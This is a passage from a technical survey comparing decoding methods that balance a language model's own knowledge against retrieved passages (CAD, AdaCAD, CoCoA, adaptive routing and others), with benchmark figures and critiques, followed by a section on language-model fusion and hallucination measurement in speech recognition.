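CoCoA's published formula almost ignores the passage in both cases, but the reported results show the opposite behaviour. With Llama3-70B, accuracy on NQ-SWAP rose from 55.7% without amplification to 88.3%, and the average over the six sets rose from 66.5% to 77.9%. An exponent below 1 is unlikely to produce such a gain, because interpolation can't help when the model prefers its remembered answer even with the passage. The gain more likely comes from the exponent of 1.5 that Jiang and colleagues found in the public code, so the results are weak evidence for the published formula.

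The ablation has a similar problem. On Llama3-8B, Khandelwal and colleagues replaced the changing exponent with a constant 0.5, and accuracy on NQ-SWAP fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. But they had not tuned the constant. The 62.5% is also higher than the 47.8% from ordinary decoding with the passage, although moving halfway back to the prior should have lowered accuracy.

CoCoA is also sensitive to its settings. In a test on 500 NQ-SWAP questions, multiplying ΔH by 0.1 instead of 1 lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 50.2%, and multiplying it by 5 lowered accuracy to 60.7%. Removing ΔH altogether gave 68.9% on the full set, which is hard to reconcile with the 50.2% when ΔH was merely reduced to a tenth.

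In the same paper, the apparent benefit of adapting the weight depends heavily on the baseline. On the original Llama3-70B, AdaCAD scored an average of 12.9 points higher than CAD at α = 1. On the version trained to follow instructions, the gap was only 0.8 points, because CAD no longer did worse than ordinary decoding.

CoDe's ablation compares its changing exponent with equal weights, again without tuning the fixed value. On dialogues with Llama2-7B, the average of six automatic scores for faithfulness and style was 52.2 for the full method, 51.4 with equal weights, and 50.2 without a separate step that re-ranks the top tokens. In that step, a token's similarity to the passage and the attention between them make up 60% of the final score, and the adaptive mixture makes up the other 40%. Without re-ranking, an automatic judge rated 85.5% of replies as faithful, compared with 86.9% for greedy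 decoding with the passage. CoDe's improvement in faithfulness therefore seems to come mainly from re-ranking, which itself uses a fixed weight.

### Adding evidence when the model is unsure

The methods for retrieved text described so far run the model twice per token. Tong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HAVE*, need only one run, with the passage included. They estimate how strongly each token of the passage contributes to the next prediction, using the model's attention to that token and the size of the internal signal it passes on. From these estimates they build an evidence distribution U over the model's top candidates. The score is

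p_with(y) + α × (H/ln V) × U(y)

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so H/ln V lies between 0 and 1. The formula assumes that an uncertain model should copy from the part of the passage it is already using. It gives no help with an answer that the passage implies but doesn't contain.

With a vocabulary of 32,000, a model that splits its probability evenly between two tokens has a normalised entropy (H/ln V) of only 0.07, so α must be large for the evidence score to change any but the closest choices. A confident error gets even less correction because its entropy is lower, as also happens in uncertainty-aware dynamic fusion.

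Tong and colleagues tested HAVE with three models on five sets of questions, and it produced the most exact answers in 11 of 15 combinations. On questions that require facts from several passages, Llama2-7B answered 55.7% correctly with HAVE, 53.3% with greedy decoding and 52.9% with CAD. When the same model answered from long and noisy search results, HAVE did slightly worse than greedy decoding (53.8% against 54.2%). Removing both refinements to the evidence distribution lowered HAVE's score on the several-passage questions from 55.7% to 54.9%. No ablation replaced the entropy term with a constant, so the entropy term's contribution is unknown.

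### Several passages at once

A changing weight has a clearer advantage when a system retrieves several documents, because a fixed weight can't adjust when the position of the useful one varies. *Entropy-Based Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* describes a method that runs the model on each document in parallel and gives more weight to predictions with low entropy.

In *MCAD-EUC*, Ou, Wang and colleagues (2026) also use entropy to balance several passages against the model's memory. Their test questions come with a correct passage, irrelevant ones and six kinds of misleading ones, such as passages that appeal to authority or give false numbers. Over four models and four datasets, their method was 3.17% more accurate on average than the best competing method. Entropy weighting also beat every fixed setting they tried. This is the most direct evidence here for adapting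 the weight, although the questions were designed to include both good and bad passages.

### The limits of confidence, and the costs

None of these signals can show which source is right. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to 1987 as the year a bridge opened, but with a passage added to its input, it gives 0.9 to 1978. The passage may correct the model's error, or it may contain a misprint. If the probabilities are the same in both cases, so are the entropies, the margin and the divergence. Any formula that uses only these numbers produces the same weight and the same year in both cases, so the year is wrong in one of them.

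Sui, Xu and colleagues also criticise methods that set the weight from the highest probability or the entropy. Some newer methods use additional signals. *D2-RAG* trains a small model on several measures of uncertainty to decide whether to retrieve a passage, then adjusts the contrast according to how useful the passage is. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) addresses conflicts between retrieved documents, where a comparison with the model's memory may not help.

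The extra computation is usually small for a system that already runs the model twice. On two graphics processors, Khandelwal and colleagues measured an average delay of 1.23 seconds for CAD, 1.24 for AdaCAD and 1.63 for CoCoA. The new settings can be a greater burden than the computation. Uncertainty-aware dynamic fusion needs two temperatures, AdaCAD needs a floor for long texts, and CoCoA has three main settings in place of one weight. Developers still need held-out data to check these settings, and they could use the same data to tune a fixed weight.

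Changing λ from token to token also complicates beam search, since a candidate can score higher just because the language model had less weight at that candidate's improbable words. Rescaling the probabilities at each step, as Zhou and Li do, makes the candidates' total scores comparable, but it hides disagreement between the models, as in the "red bus" example.

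## When the evidence is wrong, empty or counted too heavily

Most of the adaptive formulas for retrieved text follow the passage when it conflicts with the model's memory, which helps only if the passage is right. In May 2024 a search engine advised users to put glue in pizza sauce because its language model had followed a joke in a forum thread. Pham and Tran (2026) point out in *Don't Pick a Winner* that this answer was faithful to the page it came from.

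### The premise of context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues introduced context-aware decoding (CAD) in *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023). It scores each candidate token y by

(1 + α) × log p_with(y) − α × log p_prior(y)

which is the power family at τ = 1 + α. The researchers wanted to stop models from repeating what they remembered when a document contained something else. In summarisation, they reported a 14.3% gain for the model LLaMA on measures of factual accuracy, without any retraining.

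Summarisation suits the method because a summary should follow its document whether or not the document is true. Even so, whether the method helps depends on the model. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, tested CAD on summarising conversations. An automatic faithfulness score rose from 74.8 to 77.4 with Llama-3.1-8B but fell from 68.9 to 64.6 with Ministral-3-8B.

In question answering, the user usually wants the true answer, and the passage is only a means of finding it. CAD, however, is based on the premise that the passage is more trustworthy than the model's memory, and some tests share this premise. A high score on NQ-SWAP, for instance, shows that a model's answers match the altered passages, not that they are true. The premise is still common. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) also aims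 for answers based on the current passage, and treats the model's memory as the source that may be outdated or wrong.

### Sorting questions by what the model knows

To measure the harm from wrong passages, researchers need to know which questions the model could have answered by itself. Jiang and colleagues built a test for this, TriState-Bench, in three steps:

1. They collected 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms. For each one they prepared three phrasings of a question, a correct passage, and a passage with a wrong answer of the same type. One of the wrong passages describes John Adams as the first president of the United States.
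2. They asked each model all three questions without a passage, once with greedy decoding and several times with sampling. A fact counted as known if the model reliably answered all three correctly, and as unknown if it missed all three. They dropped the remaining facts as uncertain.
3. They combined the known and unknown facts with the passages to create three conditions, with 400 questions in each.

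In the correction condition, the model can't answer correctly on its own and the passage is right, so the model should follow the passage. In the resistance condition, the model can answer correctly on its own and the passage is wrong, so the model should keep its own answer. In the agreement condition, the model's answer and the passage are both right, so the answer should not change.

The researchers then varied τ, the weight on the passage. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one, for two of the four models.

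| τ | Llama3-8B: correction | Resistance | Agreement | Llama2-13B: correction | Resistance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no passage) | 2.0 | **91.5** | 91.0 | 0.0 | **94.3** | **94.3** |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 71.0 | **92.5** | 11.8 | 62.8 | **94.3** |
| 0.5 | 40.8 | 42.5 | 89.3 | 38.5 | 29.3 | 93.8 |
| 0.75 | **70.5** | 17.8 | 81.8 | 71.5 | 11.3 | 94.0 |
| 1 (ordinary use of the passage) | 59.5 | 4.5 | 64.8 | **86.5** | 1.8 | 93.8 |
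| 1.25 | 44.5 | 1.5 | 41.5 | 85.3 | 1.8 | 92.0 |
| 1.5 | 33.0 | 1.0 | 30.5 | 80.3 | 1.5 | 85.5 |
| 2 (CAD with α = 1) | 21.8 | 0.8 | 21.3 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 72.5 |

As τ rises from 0 to 0.75, Llama3-8B's score rises from 2% to 71% on correction and falls from 92% to 18% on resistance. Each question's answer reverses at its own threshold between 0 and 1, so a larger τ reverses more answers in both conditions. By τ = 1, nearly all the known answers are lost, so CAD can't do much more damage on resistance or undo any of it. When asked for the capital of France and given a passage that named Lyon, all four models answered "Paris" at τ = 0 and "Lyon" at τ = 1 and above.

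A weight in the middle is a poor compromise. If the passage were right in half of all conflicts, Llama2-13B would answer 47% of these questions correctly at τ = 0 and 44% at τ = 1, but only 34% at τ = 0.5. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B also do worse at 0.5 than at either end. One reason may be that most names take several tokens, so with a middling weight the model can start with the remembered name and continue with the one from the passage. Of the weights in the table, τ = 0 (ignoring the passage) is best for Llama2-13B if the passage is right in fewer than about 52% of conflicts, and τ = 1 is best otherwise. Llama3-8B is an exception, since 0.75 beats 1 in all three conditions, but that has to do with the length of its answers.

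### Run-on answers, cut-off answers and filler

The score fell as τ rose from 0.75 to 2, even in the agreement condition, where both sources are right. It dropped from 82% to 21% for Llama3-8B, from 87% to 36% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 81% to 25% for Mistral-7B. Jiang and colleagues found a different fault in each model.

When the researchers asked Llama3-8B which country has the most pyramids, it answered "Sudan" at τ = 0.75. At τ = 2 it didn't stop after the answer but went on to copy the passage, including the estimated number of pyramids. Having more text to copy from the passage made stopping slightly less likely, and extrapolation amplified that change.

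Qwen2.5-7B stopped too soon, shortening "Greenland shark" to "Greenland" and "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander". The paper attributes this to extrapolation amplifying the model's strong prior for stopping. But above τ = 1 the prior has a negative exponent, so a strong prior for stopping should make the model stop later. Under the paper's formula, answers get shorter only if the passage makes stopping more likely. That could happen if the passage makes the model more confident that the answer is complete.

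Mistral-7B produced rows of underscores, website copyright notices and fragments such as "Instructions:". The tiny prior probabilities of these outputs inflate their scores, as with "NetMessage" in contrastive decoding. The formulas in this comparison have no plausibility cutoff to remove them.

Length also affects comparisons between methods. The public code for CoCoA, one of the adaptive methods, prevents the model from stopping before its fifth token. In one of Tao and Agrawal's tests on Llama-3.1-8B, CoCoA scored 17.6% with that rule and 64.6% without it.

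### Routing between the passage and the memory

Since no fixed τ works for both correction and resistance, Jiang and colleagues proposed adaptive regime routing, which can move τ to either side of 1. At each token, the method compares the highest probability in the predictions with and without the passage. It then uses the JSD between the two distributions, as AdaCAD does, to set the size of the adjustment:

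- If the highest probability is greater with the passage, τ = 1 + JSD.
- Otherwise, τ = 1 − JSD.

Suppose a model gives 1987 a probability of 0.99 as the year a bridge opened, and 1978 a probability of 0.01. With a passage, it gives 1987 a probability of 0.10 and 1978 a probability of 0.90. The model is more confident without the passage, and the JSD is 0.72, so τ is 0.28 and 1987 keeps a probability of 0.94. But if the passage had raised the probability of 1978 to 0.995, the method would have set τ close to 2 and made 1978 almost certain. The rule relies on the more confident prediction being right more often.

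The next table compares ordinary greedy decoding, which uses the passage at τ = 1, with adaptive regime routing. The last column is for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with passages that contain the answer. All figures are exact-match percentages.

| Model | Resistance | Correction | Agreement | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 4.5 → 33.3 | 59.5 → 75.0 | 64.8 → 76.8 | 31.6 → 36.4 |
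| Mistral-7B | 5.3 → 22.5 | 91.3 → 88.0 | 82.8 → 82.0 | 39.3 → 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 → 15.8 | 89.5 → 85.8 | 86.0 → 88.3 | 60.4 → 48.4 |
| Llama2-13B | 1.8 → 17.0 | 86.5 → 84.3 | 93.8 → 93.8 | 46.5 → 43.4 |

Routing gives a better balance than any single weight. On Llama2-13B it does better than τ = 0.75 on both correction and resistance. It still loses most of the known answers. Llama3-8B could answer 91.5% of the resistance questions without a passage but kept only a third of them.

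Routing hurts performance on questions with good passages. Qwen2.5-7B dropped by 12 points on Natural Questions, presumably because it was often confident in wrong answers from memory, though it gained nearly 6 points on trivia questions. Averaged over the study's five test sets, routing improved only Llama3-8B, by 5 points, and left three other models within 0.3 points of greedy decoding.

### Weaknesses of the test

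Exact match counts a correct answer as wrong if extra text follows it, so format accounts for part of the collapse above τ = 1. Token F1 is more lenient because it combines the share of the output's words that are correct with the share of the correct words that the output includes. On correction, Llama3-8B with CAD has an F1 of 41 but only 22% exact matches. On resistance its F1 is only 7, so extra text is not the main cause of its failures there. Format probably explains much of Llama3-8B's gain from routing in the other two conditions, where the passage is right and a lower τ keeps the model from copying extra text.

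Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is trained to follow instructions, is an extreme case. It answers in full sentences, so even correct answers can fail an exact-match test, and no method got more than 3% exact matches on TriState-Bench.

The prompt may also have lowered some of the resistance scores. When it includes a passage, it begins "Using only the references listed below", so a model that resists a wrong passage is not following its instructions. A prompt that allowed the model to use its own knowledge might have given different results.

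The selection of questions also favours a method based on confidence. Resistance includes only facts that the model reliably gets right, and correction only facts that it reliably misses. Real use would also involve many uncertain facts in between, where comparing confidence is probably a weaker guide. Jiang and colleagues also leave out questions where both the model's memory and the passage are wrong. No τ can reliably give the right answer to those, and the best response would be to decline.

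All the models are small by current standards, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The results vary among the instruction-trained versions. Routing raised resistance from 0.8% to 24.5% on Llama3-8B-Instruct, but only from 0.5% to 11% on the chat version of Llama2-13B. It also lowered the Llama2 model's correction from 77% to 59%, so that model's overall score fell by 6 points.

### Stating how often the passages are right

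Pham and Tran ran a similar test that allowed the system to decline to answer. Their benchmark, GRACE, supplies facts from the Wikidata database instead of text passages. It presents the same question with the right facts, with a crucial fact missing, with a wrong answer in its place, or with both the right and the wrong answer. A system's score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining counts as zero.

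In 267 cases, Llama-3.1-8B could answer the question by itself but received wrong facts. With an ordinary prompt, it gave a wrong answer in 19.9% of these cases. This rose to 47.9% with CAD and to 69.7% with AdaCAD, which raises α as the JSD grows. All three methods gave the right answer in only 11 to 13% of cases, so the amplification mostly turned refusals into wrong answers. When the facts were right, AdaCAD scored highest of all the methods, at 66.8 compared with 55.7 for the ordinary prompt.

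The experiment also shows why AdaCAD's weight doesn't help here. On questions with wrong facts, the average α was almost the same whether the model knew the answer (0.375) or not (0.367). This supports the earlier point that the JSD can't be used to tell which source is right.

Pham and Tran conclude that the system needs an estimate of how often its evidence is right, which they call π. In their analysis, the score of any method that ignores π changes linearly with π, from the method's score on wrong evidence to its score on right evidence. A system that knows π can instead switch to whichever method scores best at that value. In the Llama2-13B figures above, the best τ likewise switches from 0 to 1 when π is about 52%.

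Their own system asks the model to write down what it knows before it answers, estimates how reliable each of these notes is, and gives every candidate answer a probability P. It learns these probabilities from data in which the share of right evidence is π₀ = 0.25. For a candidate that comes from the evidence, it then adjusts P to the user's value of π:

logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit π₀

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)). If a user knows that 75% of the evidence is right, the adjustment multiplies the odds by 9. A candidate with a probability of 0.40 then has one of 0.86. The system answers only if its best candidate is above 0.5, so it would decline in the first case and answer in the second.

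At π = 0.25, this system scored 35.0 on GRACE with Llama-3.1-8B, against 27.5 for the best alternative. It worked less well on other material. On a set of altered documents, it gave its answers an average probability of 0.49, though only 18% were right. On questions about housing law, where the model itself was wrong 60% of the time, it scored 2.0 with a larger Qwen model, against 11.4 for an ordinary prompt. A developer could still use the main idea without the rest of the system, by checking a sample of retrieved passages by hand and choosing between τ = 0 and τ = 1 based on the share that are right.

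### Passages that add nothing

A passage can cause a wrong answer without containing an error. Tao and Agrawal use the term "neutral regression" for cases where a model answers correctly on its own but wrongly when given a passage with no useful information. In one example, the model correctly answers on its own that the United States normalised relations with China on January 1, 1979. Given a passage that mentions an announcement in 1978, it answers "1978".

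No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding applies a two-stage gate at every token. The first stage detects tokens where the passage makes little difference. If the JSD is at most 0.3 and the prior's top token leads the second by at least 0.30, the system uses the prior alone (τ = 0). Otherwise, the second stage checks the prediction made with the passage. If its top token leads by at least 0.05, the system uses that prediction unchanged (τ = 1). If neither condition holds, the system amplifies the passage, normally with CoCoA.

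The table shows the percentage of exact matches for Llama-3.1-8B. Restated passages repeat the right answer, and distracting passages contain related facts, such as another date. The helpful passages are paired with questions that the model gets wrong without a passage.

| Method | Restated | Distracting | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 58.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| Passage, no amplification | 77.6 | 36.2 | 51.9 |
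| CAD | 60.4 | 11.4 | 53.1 |
| AdaCAD | 80.0 | 31.4 | 55.4 |
| CoCoA, free to stop | 72.8 | 64.6 | 59.9 |
| Two-stage gate | **84.4** | **66.0** | **64.1** |

On distracting passages, CAD lost more than four fifths of the accuracy the model had without a passage. But some of these passages contradict the right answer. One states that all the American states had ratified the Articles of Confederation by 1780, although the right answer is 1781.

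The gate's advantage on distracting passages is also uncertain, because the paper's tables disagree. In two of them, the gate scores only 30% and 31% on such passages with the same model and settings. The second figure comes from 100 questions, of which the model answered 50% correctly without a passage and 29% with one. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers by meaning, the model scored 41% without a passage, 51% with a passage but no amplification, 33% with CAD and 52% with the gate. By that measure, the distracting passages helped on average, and only amplifying them did harm.

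The name "No-Worse" overstates the method's guarantee. The method reproduces the answer the model would give without the passage only if the first stage applies at every token and decoding is greedy. The researchers measured the remaining harm on questions that the model had answered correctly and confidently on its own. With restated passages, the gate kept 97.4% of these answers. With distracting passages, it kept 89.4% according to one table and 79.4% according to another.

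A stricter setting protects more answers but makes less use of good passages. In a sweep with only the first stage, raising the JSD limit from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share of answers kept despite distracting passages from 78.6% to 94.4%, but reduced accuracy with helpful passages from 90.2% to 45.5%. Tao and Agrawal chose the limit of 0.3 on the same questions as in this test, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic. They used the same setting for the other models and test sets.

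The gate amplified the passage for only 1 to 2% of tokens, and removing amplification made almost no difference on a small sample. The method therefore mostly switches between τ = 0 and τ = 1, the two weights that did best on the conflicts in TriState-Bench.

### Amplifying only the answers that need it

*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared CAD, the two-stage gate and other methods with ordinary sampling with the passage, using six newer instruction-tuned models. The table shows how much CAD's scores changed from that baseline, in points, at different values of α. The altered passages contain false answers that are scored as correct, while the ordinary passages are unchanged.

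| α | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered passages | +3.7 | +5.9 | +7.8 | +8.0 |
| Ordinary passages | +0.2 | −0.1 | −2.1 | −7.7 |

The losses are much smaller than on TriState-Bench, probably because these models keep to short answers when told to. But at α = 1, CAD still turned 12.2% of the correct answers on ordinary passages into errors, compared with 2.7% for sampling a second time. Raising α from 1 to 2 gained almost nothing on altered passages and lost another 5.6 points on ordinary ones.

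The two-stage gate added only 0.3 points on altered passages and 0.1 on ordinary ones. This comparison starts from answers that already use the passage, so it doesn't measure how well the gate protects the model's own knowledge. But it suggests that developers who are satisfied with ordinary use of the passage would gain little from the gate.

Lee and colleagues propose checking each answer before changing it. Their system first answers normally and keeps the answer if the same words appear in the passage. If they don't, it tries CAD and then a second contrastive method, checking each new answer the same way. A further rule rejects a new answer that repeats the model's memory when the passage better supports a different answer. The full procedure gained 12.5 points on altered passages and 2.3 on ordinary ones, and it made only 4 of 24,639 correct answers wrong. It processed 1.7 times as many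 tokens as ordinary sampling.

The check is useful even with plain CAD. When the researchers applied CAD only to unsupported answers, its score on ordinary passages rose from 72.6 to 76.0, above the 74.7 of ordinary sampling, and its score on altered passages stayed about the same. The method suits short answers that appear word for word in the passage, since a paraphrase would fail the check. Like CAD, it also assumes that the passage is correct, so if the passage names Lyon as the capital of France, the check accepts "Lyon" and marks "Paris" for repair.

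### Finding the cause

Developers can tell most of these failures apart by running the same questions at τ = 0, τ = 1 and the weight they intend to use. They also need to read some outputs, because exact-match scoring marks a correct answer followed by extra text as wrong.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer repeats the model's memory although the passage is right | Too little weight on the passage, or a model that underuses it | Raise τ to 1. Go higher only for answers that the passage doesn't support |
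| The answer is right at τ = 0 but repeats the passage's error at τ = 1 | A wrong passage | Estimate how often passages are right. Use the prior alone if they are mostly wrong, and let the system decline |
| The system declines at τ = 1 but gives wrong answers at a higher τ | Amplification of weak or wrong evidence | Return to τ = 1 and require a minimum probability before answering |
| A right answer continues into copied text, or stops after its first word | Extrapolation has distorted the choice between continuing and stopping | Lower τ to 1 or slightly below, and check the stopping rules in the code |
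| Underscores, website notices or other filler | Division by very small prior probabilities | Add a plausibility cutoff or lower τ |
| A right answer changes although the passage adds nothing | Small differences between the two predictions | Use the prior alone where the predictions are similar and the prior is confident |
| Nearly every method scores close to zero | Full-sentence answers scored by exact match | Ask for short answers, or score by meaning |

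## Speech recognition: which errors fall and which rise

Speech recognition is easier to score than open-ended question answering because the output can be compared with a correct transcript (the reference). A scoring program aligns the two with as few edits as possible and sorts the edits into substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) and insertions (extra words). The word error rate (WER) counts all three together, so when a change in the mix lowers it, the separate counts are needed to see which errors fell and whether any rose.

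Schmitt and colleagues used this split to compare two ways of adding a large language model to a recogniser. In the integrated model, the language model receives the processed audio as part of its prompt and writes the transcript. Shallow fusion keeps the language model and the acoustic model separate. They trained both systems on the same 25,000 hours of speech and used language models from the same family, Qwen2. They also added the acoustic score to the integrated model, which gives more weight to the audio it already receives.

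### How the acoustic score works

The score comes from a method called connectionist temporal classification (CTC). The acoustic model divides the recording into slices, here 60 milliseconds long. For each slice, it assigns a probability to every token and to a "blank", which means no new token starts there. To turn a sequence of tokens and blanks into text, the program merges neighbouring copies of the same token and then removes the blanks. A text's score is the total probability of the sequences that reduce to it.

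Suppose a recording has only two slices. The model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 in the first and 0.3 in the second, and gives the rest to the blank. Three sequences reduce to "no": the word in both slices (0.18), in the first only (0.42) and in the second only (0.12). "No" therefore scores 0.72, the sum of the three. "No no" scores zero because it needs a blank between the two words, which requires at least three slices.

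This makes CTC a useful check on a language model. Each prediction ignores the words already written, so a phrase doesn't become more likely just because the system has written it once, and each repetition needs its own slices of audio. Leaving out a clearly spoken word also lowers the score, because the slices that contain it must then count as blanks. But because CTC ignores the surrounding words, it has trouble choosing between words that sound alike.

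### Reading a gain

The table shows errors on the test set as percentages of the words in the reference transcripts.

| Integrated model | Acoustic score | Substitutions | Deletions | Insertions | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | No | 3.75 | 1.53 | 1.59 | 6.88 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Yes | 3.81 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 6.14 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | No | 3.71 | 1.42 | 1.49 | 6.62 |
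| 1.5 billion parameters | Yes | 3.74 | 1.19 | 1.13 | 6.06 |
| 7 billion parameters | No | 3.63 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 6.13 |
| 7 billion parameters | Yes | 3.70 | 1.23 | 1.12 | 6.05 |

For the smallest model, adding the acoustic score reduced deletions (missing words) by 36 and insertions (extra words) by 43 per 10,000 words, but increased substitutions (wrong words) by 6. Substitutions may have risen because some words that the system used to omit now appear in the wrong form. The acoustic score may also favour some sound-alikes that the language model would have rejected.

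With the 7-billion-parameter model, deletions fell by 19 per 10,000 words, but substitutions rose by 7 and insertions by 4, so the WER hardly changed. The larger model made far fewer insertions to begin with, which left less for the acoustic score to correct.

Even for the smallest model, the drop in insertions is not very reliable. On the development set, the acoustic score removed 46 deletions but only 7 insertions per 10,000 words. Schmitt and colleagues found that one or a few recordings often accounted for most insertions, so the size of the drop depends on whether a test set contains such recordings.

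Shallow fusion had a lower WER than any system in the table, at 5.84%, 5.78% and 5.73% for the three sizes. The researchers didn't split its errors by type, so it is unclear which errors it avoided. Part of its lead came from the choice of tokens. When the integrated model with 1.5 billion parameters used the recogniser's smaller vocabulary and the acoustic score, it matched shallow fusion with a WER of 5.80%.

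### Repeated phrases

In the recordings with many insertions, most of the output was usually correct, but the model kept repeating a phrase. Frieske and Shi (2024) call this an oscillation in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*. In their example, the speaker says "indeed ah" and the recogniser outputs "indeed" surrounded by ten copies of "ay" and an "a". The reference has two words, so one substitution and ten insertions give a WER of 550%.

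Search settings can cause such loops. When Schmitt and colleagues divided each candidate's total log-probability by its length (length normalisation) and used a beam of 32, the integrated model sometimes inserted more than 500 words into a single transcript. In a test set of 100,000 words, one such transcript would raise the WER by half a percentage point.

For example, suppose the correct transcript has ten tokens and a total log-probability of −5, or −0.5 per token. A looping version adds 500 tokens, each with a log-probability of −0.01 because the repetitions before it make it nearly certain. Its total is −10, but its average is about −0.02, so it wins after normalisation. Without normalisation, the correct transcript beats the loop, but a four-token fragment with a total of −4 would beat the correct transcript.

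On the development set, widening the beam from 1 to 32 with length normalisation raised the smallest model's word error rate (WER) from 6.13% to 7.49%. Without normalisation, the WER was 6.14%, but the model was biased towards short outputs and omitted more words. The systems that used the acoustic score needed no normalisation and improved slightly as the beam grew.

Loops can also distort a comparison between models. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) tested Whisper on speakers with dysarthria, a condition that makes speech hard to understand. The character error rate was initially 103.6%. The recogniser could output up to 200 tokens for recordings that lasted 2.4 seconds on average, which left room for loops. Blocking repeats, widening the beam and tying the maximum length to the recording's duration lowered the error rate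 by 26 points. The same changes lowered it by less than 5 points for versions of Whisper fine-tuned on dysarthric speech, so over 20 points of their apparent advantage had come from the search settings. A short limit for every recording would have cut off the longer ones, replacing insertions with deletions.

### Unfamiliar recordings

Shallow fusion was no longer ahead when Schmitt and colleagues tested a wider range of speech. The table compares shallow fusion with the integrated model plus the acoustic score, both using a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. The training data included audiobooks and parliamentary speeches.

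| Recordings | Shallow fusion WER (%) | Integrated model with acoustic score WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, easier set | **1.52** | 1.95 |
| Audiobooks, harder set | **2.99** | 3.79 |
| European Parliament | **6.00** | 6.23 |
| TED talks | **4.11** | 4.24 |
| Podcasts and online video | 12.95 | **11.59** |
| Earnings calls (SPGISpeech) | 5.62 | **4.45** |
| Earnings calls, many accents (Earnings22) | 34.19 | **30.01** |
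| Meetings | 21.11 | **20.06** |
| Average | 11.06 | **10.29** |

About two thirds of the difference in the average comes from one set, the earnings calls with many accents. The researchers say the reversal needs further analysis. The mixing weight may be one cause, since a λ that suits audiobooks may not suit meetings. Extra training on transcripts of the training speech can't fully explain the reversal, because both the language model in shallow fusion and the integrated model received it. Without a breakdown of the errors, we also can't tell whether shallow fusion invented more text on these recordings or misheard more words.

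The result doesn't rule out shallow fusion for new kinds of speech. Futami and Kawahara used it to reduce errors on earnings calls, after training the language model on text from such calls. Replacing the language model is easier in shallow fusion than in an integrated model. But more transcribed speech may help more than either method. Canary-Qwen, a recogniser trained on far more of it, averaged 5.63% on the same eight sets.

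### Where the acoustic score runs out

Even if CTC is good at catching loops and omissions, its value also depends on how far it can help with the remaining errors. Novosad (2026), in *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, used a small recogniser with 22 million parameters to generate up to 128 candidate transcripts for each of 2,864 audiobook recordings. The recogniser's first choices had a WER of 6.02%. Always picking the best candidate would have lowered it to 3.53%, so better transcripts were often among the candidates.

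Novosad first tried eleven ways of choosing among 16 candidates, nearly all using only information from the acoustic model. None was significantly better than taking the first choice. The acoustic score was a worse guide in longer lists, probably because they contained more near-copies whose scores differed for reasons unrelated to the words. Its rank correlation with the true error rate (−1 would be a perfect ranking) weakened from −0.57 with four candidates to −0.27 with 128.

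The language model RoBERTa ranked the long lists better, with a correlation of −0.46. It scores a sentence by hiding each token in turn and measuring how well it can predict that token from the rest of the sentence. The table shows RoBERTa's contribution.

| Choice among 128 candidates | WER |
|---|---|
| Recogniser's first choice | 6.02% |
| Language model alone | 9.75% |
| Weighted sum of acoustic and language model scores | 5.89% |
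| Consensus weighted by the language model | 5.53% |
| Best candidate every time | 3.53% |

The consensus method picks the candidate that differs from the others by the fewest characters on average, and gives plausible candidates more influence. The acoustic model still affects the result because it determines which candidates are on the list. Novosad divided the language model's score by 10 before turning it into a weight. In a test with 16 candidates, this gave a WER of 5.79%, while using the full score raised it to 7.93%.

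On separate test recordings, the same settings lowered the WER from 5.96% to 5.42%. They also helped on TED talks and in moderate noise, but not on speeches from the European Parliament, where 91.5% of the candidate lists contained nothing better than the first choice. They gave no reliable gain when the noise was as loud as the speech, because the candidates were poor.

Novosad's conclusion that the missing information is linguistic, not acoustic, is true of this recogniser's acoustic scores, but the recording itself may contain more. A version of the recogniser about three times as large had a WER of 4.78% without a language model, a bigger improvement than RoBERTa gave the small one. The consensus method also left open 81% of the gap between the first choice and the best candidate. A language model with no access to the recording has little basis for choosing between two candidates that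 are both good English.

### Why word error rate hides hallucination

All these results are reported as WER, which weights every word equally. Suppose a farmer says "Ailsa kept the bees in the old barn", and one recogniser writes "an old barn" for "the old barn" while another writes "Alice" for "Ailsa". Each has made one substitution in eight words, for a WER of 12.5%, but the second has named the wrong person.

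Two recognisers can therefore have almost the same WER but very different rates of invented text. In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to identify hallucinations by comparing transcripts with their references. On one set of conversational speech, an English version of Whisper-small had a WER of 20.8% and hallucinated in 10.7% of recordings. HuBERT, which has no text-generating decoder, had a WER of 21.3% and hallucinated in 2.4%. These hallucination rates are approximate, because in a separate check GPT-4o mini agreed with a human annotator on 60% of examples, and two humans agreed on 71%.

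To test the measure, Frieske and Shi tried to make recognisers hallucinate by adding recordings with unrelated transcripts to the training data. One of these models had a WER of 6.99% on clear audiobooks, slightly better than the 7.27% of a model trained only on correct transcripts.

A low WER doesn't rule out hallucination in a single transcript either. For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had annotators listen to 3,611 difficult excerpts from earnings calls and mark any text from seven recognisers that had no phonetic match in the audio. They found such text in transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25%, or one error in 16 words. On average, each recogniser's ten most common hallucinations, such as "thank you" and "okay", made up over half of its total.

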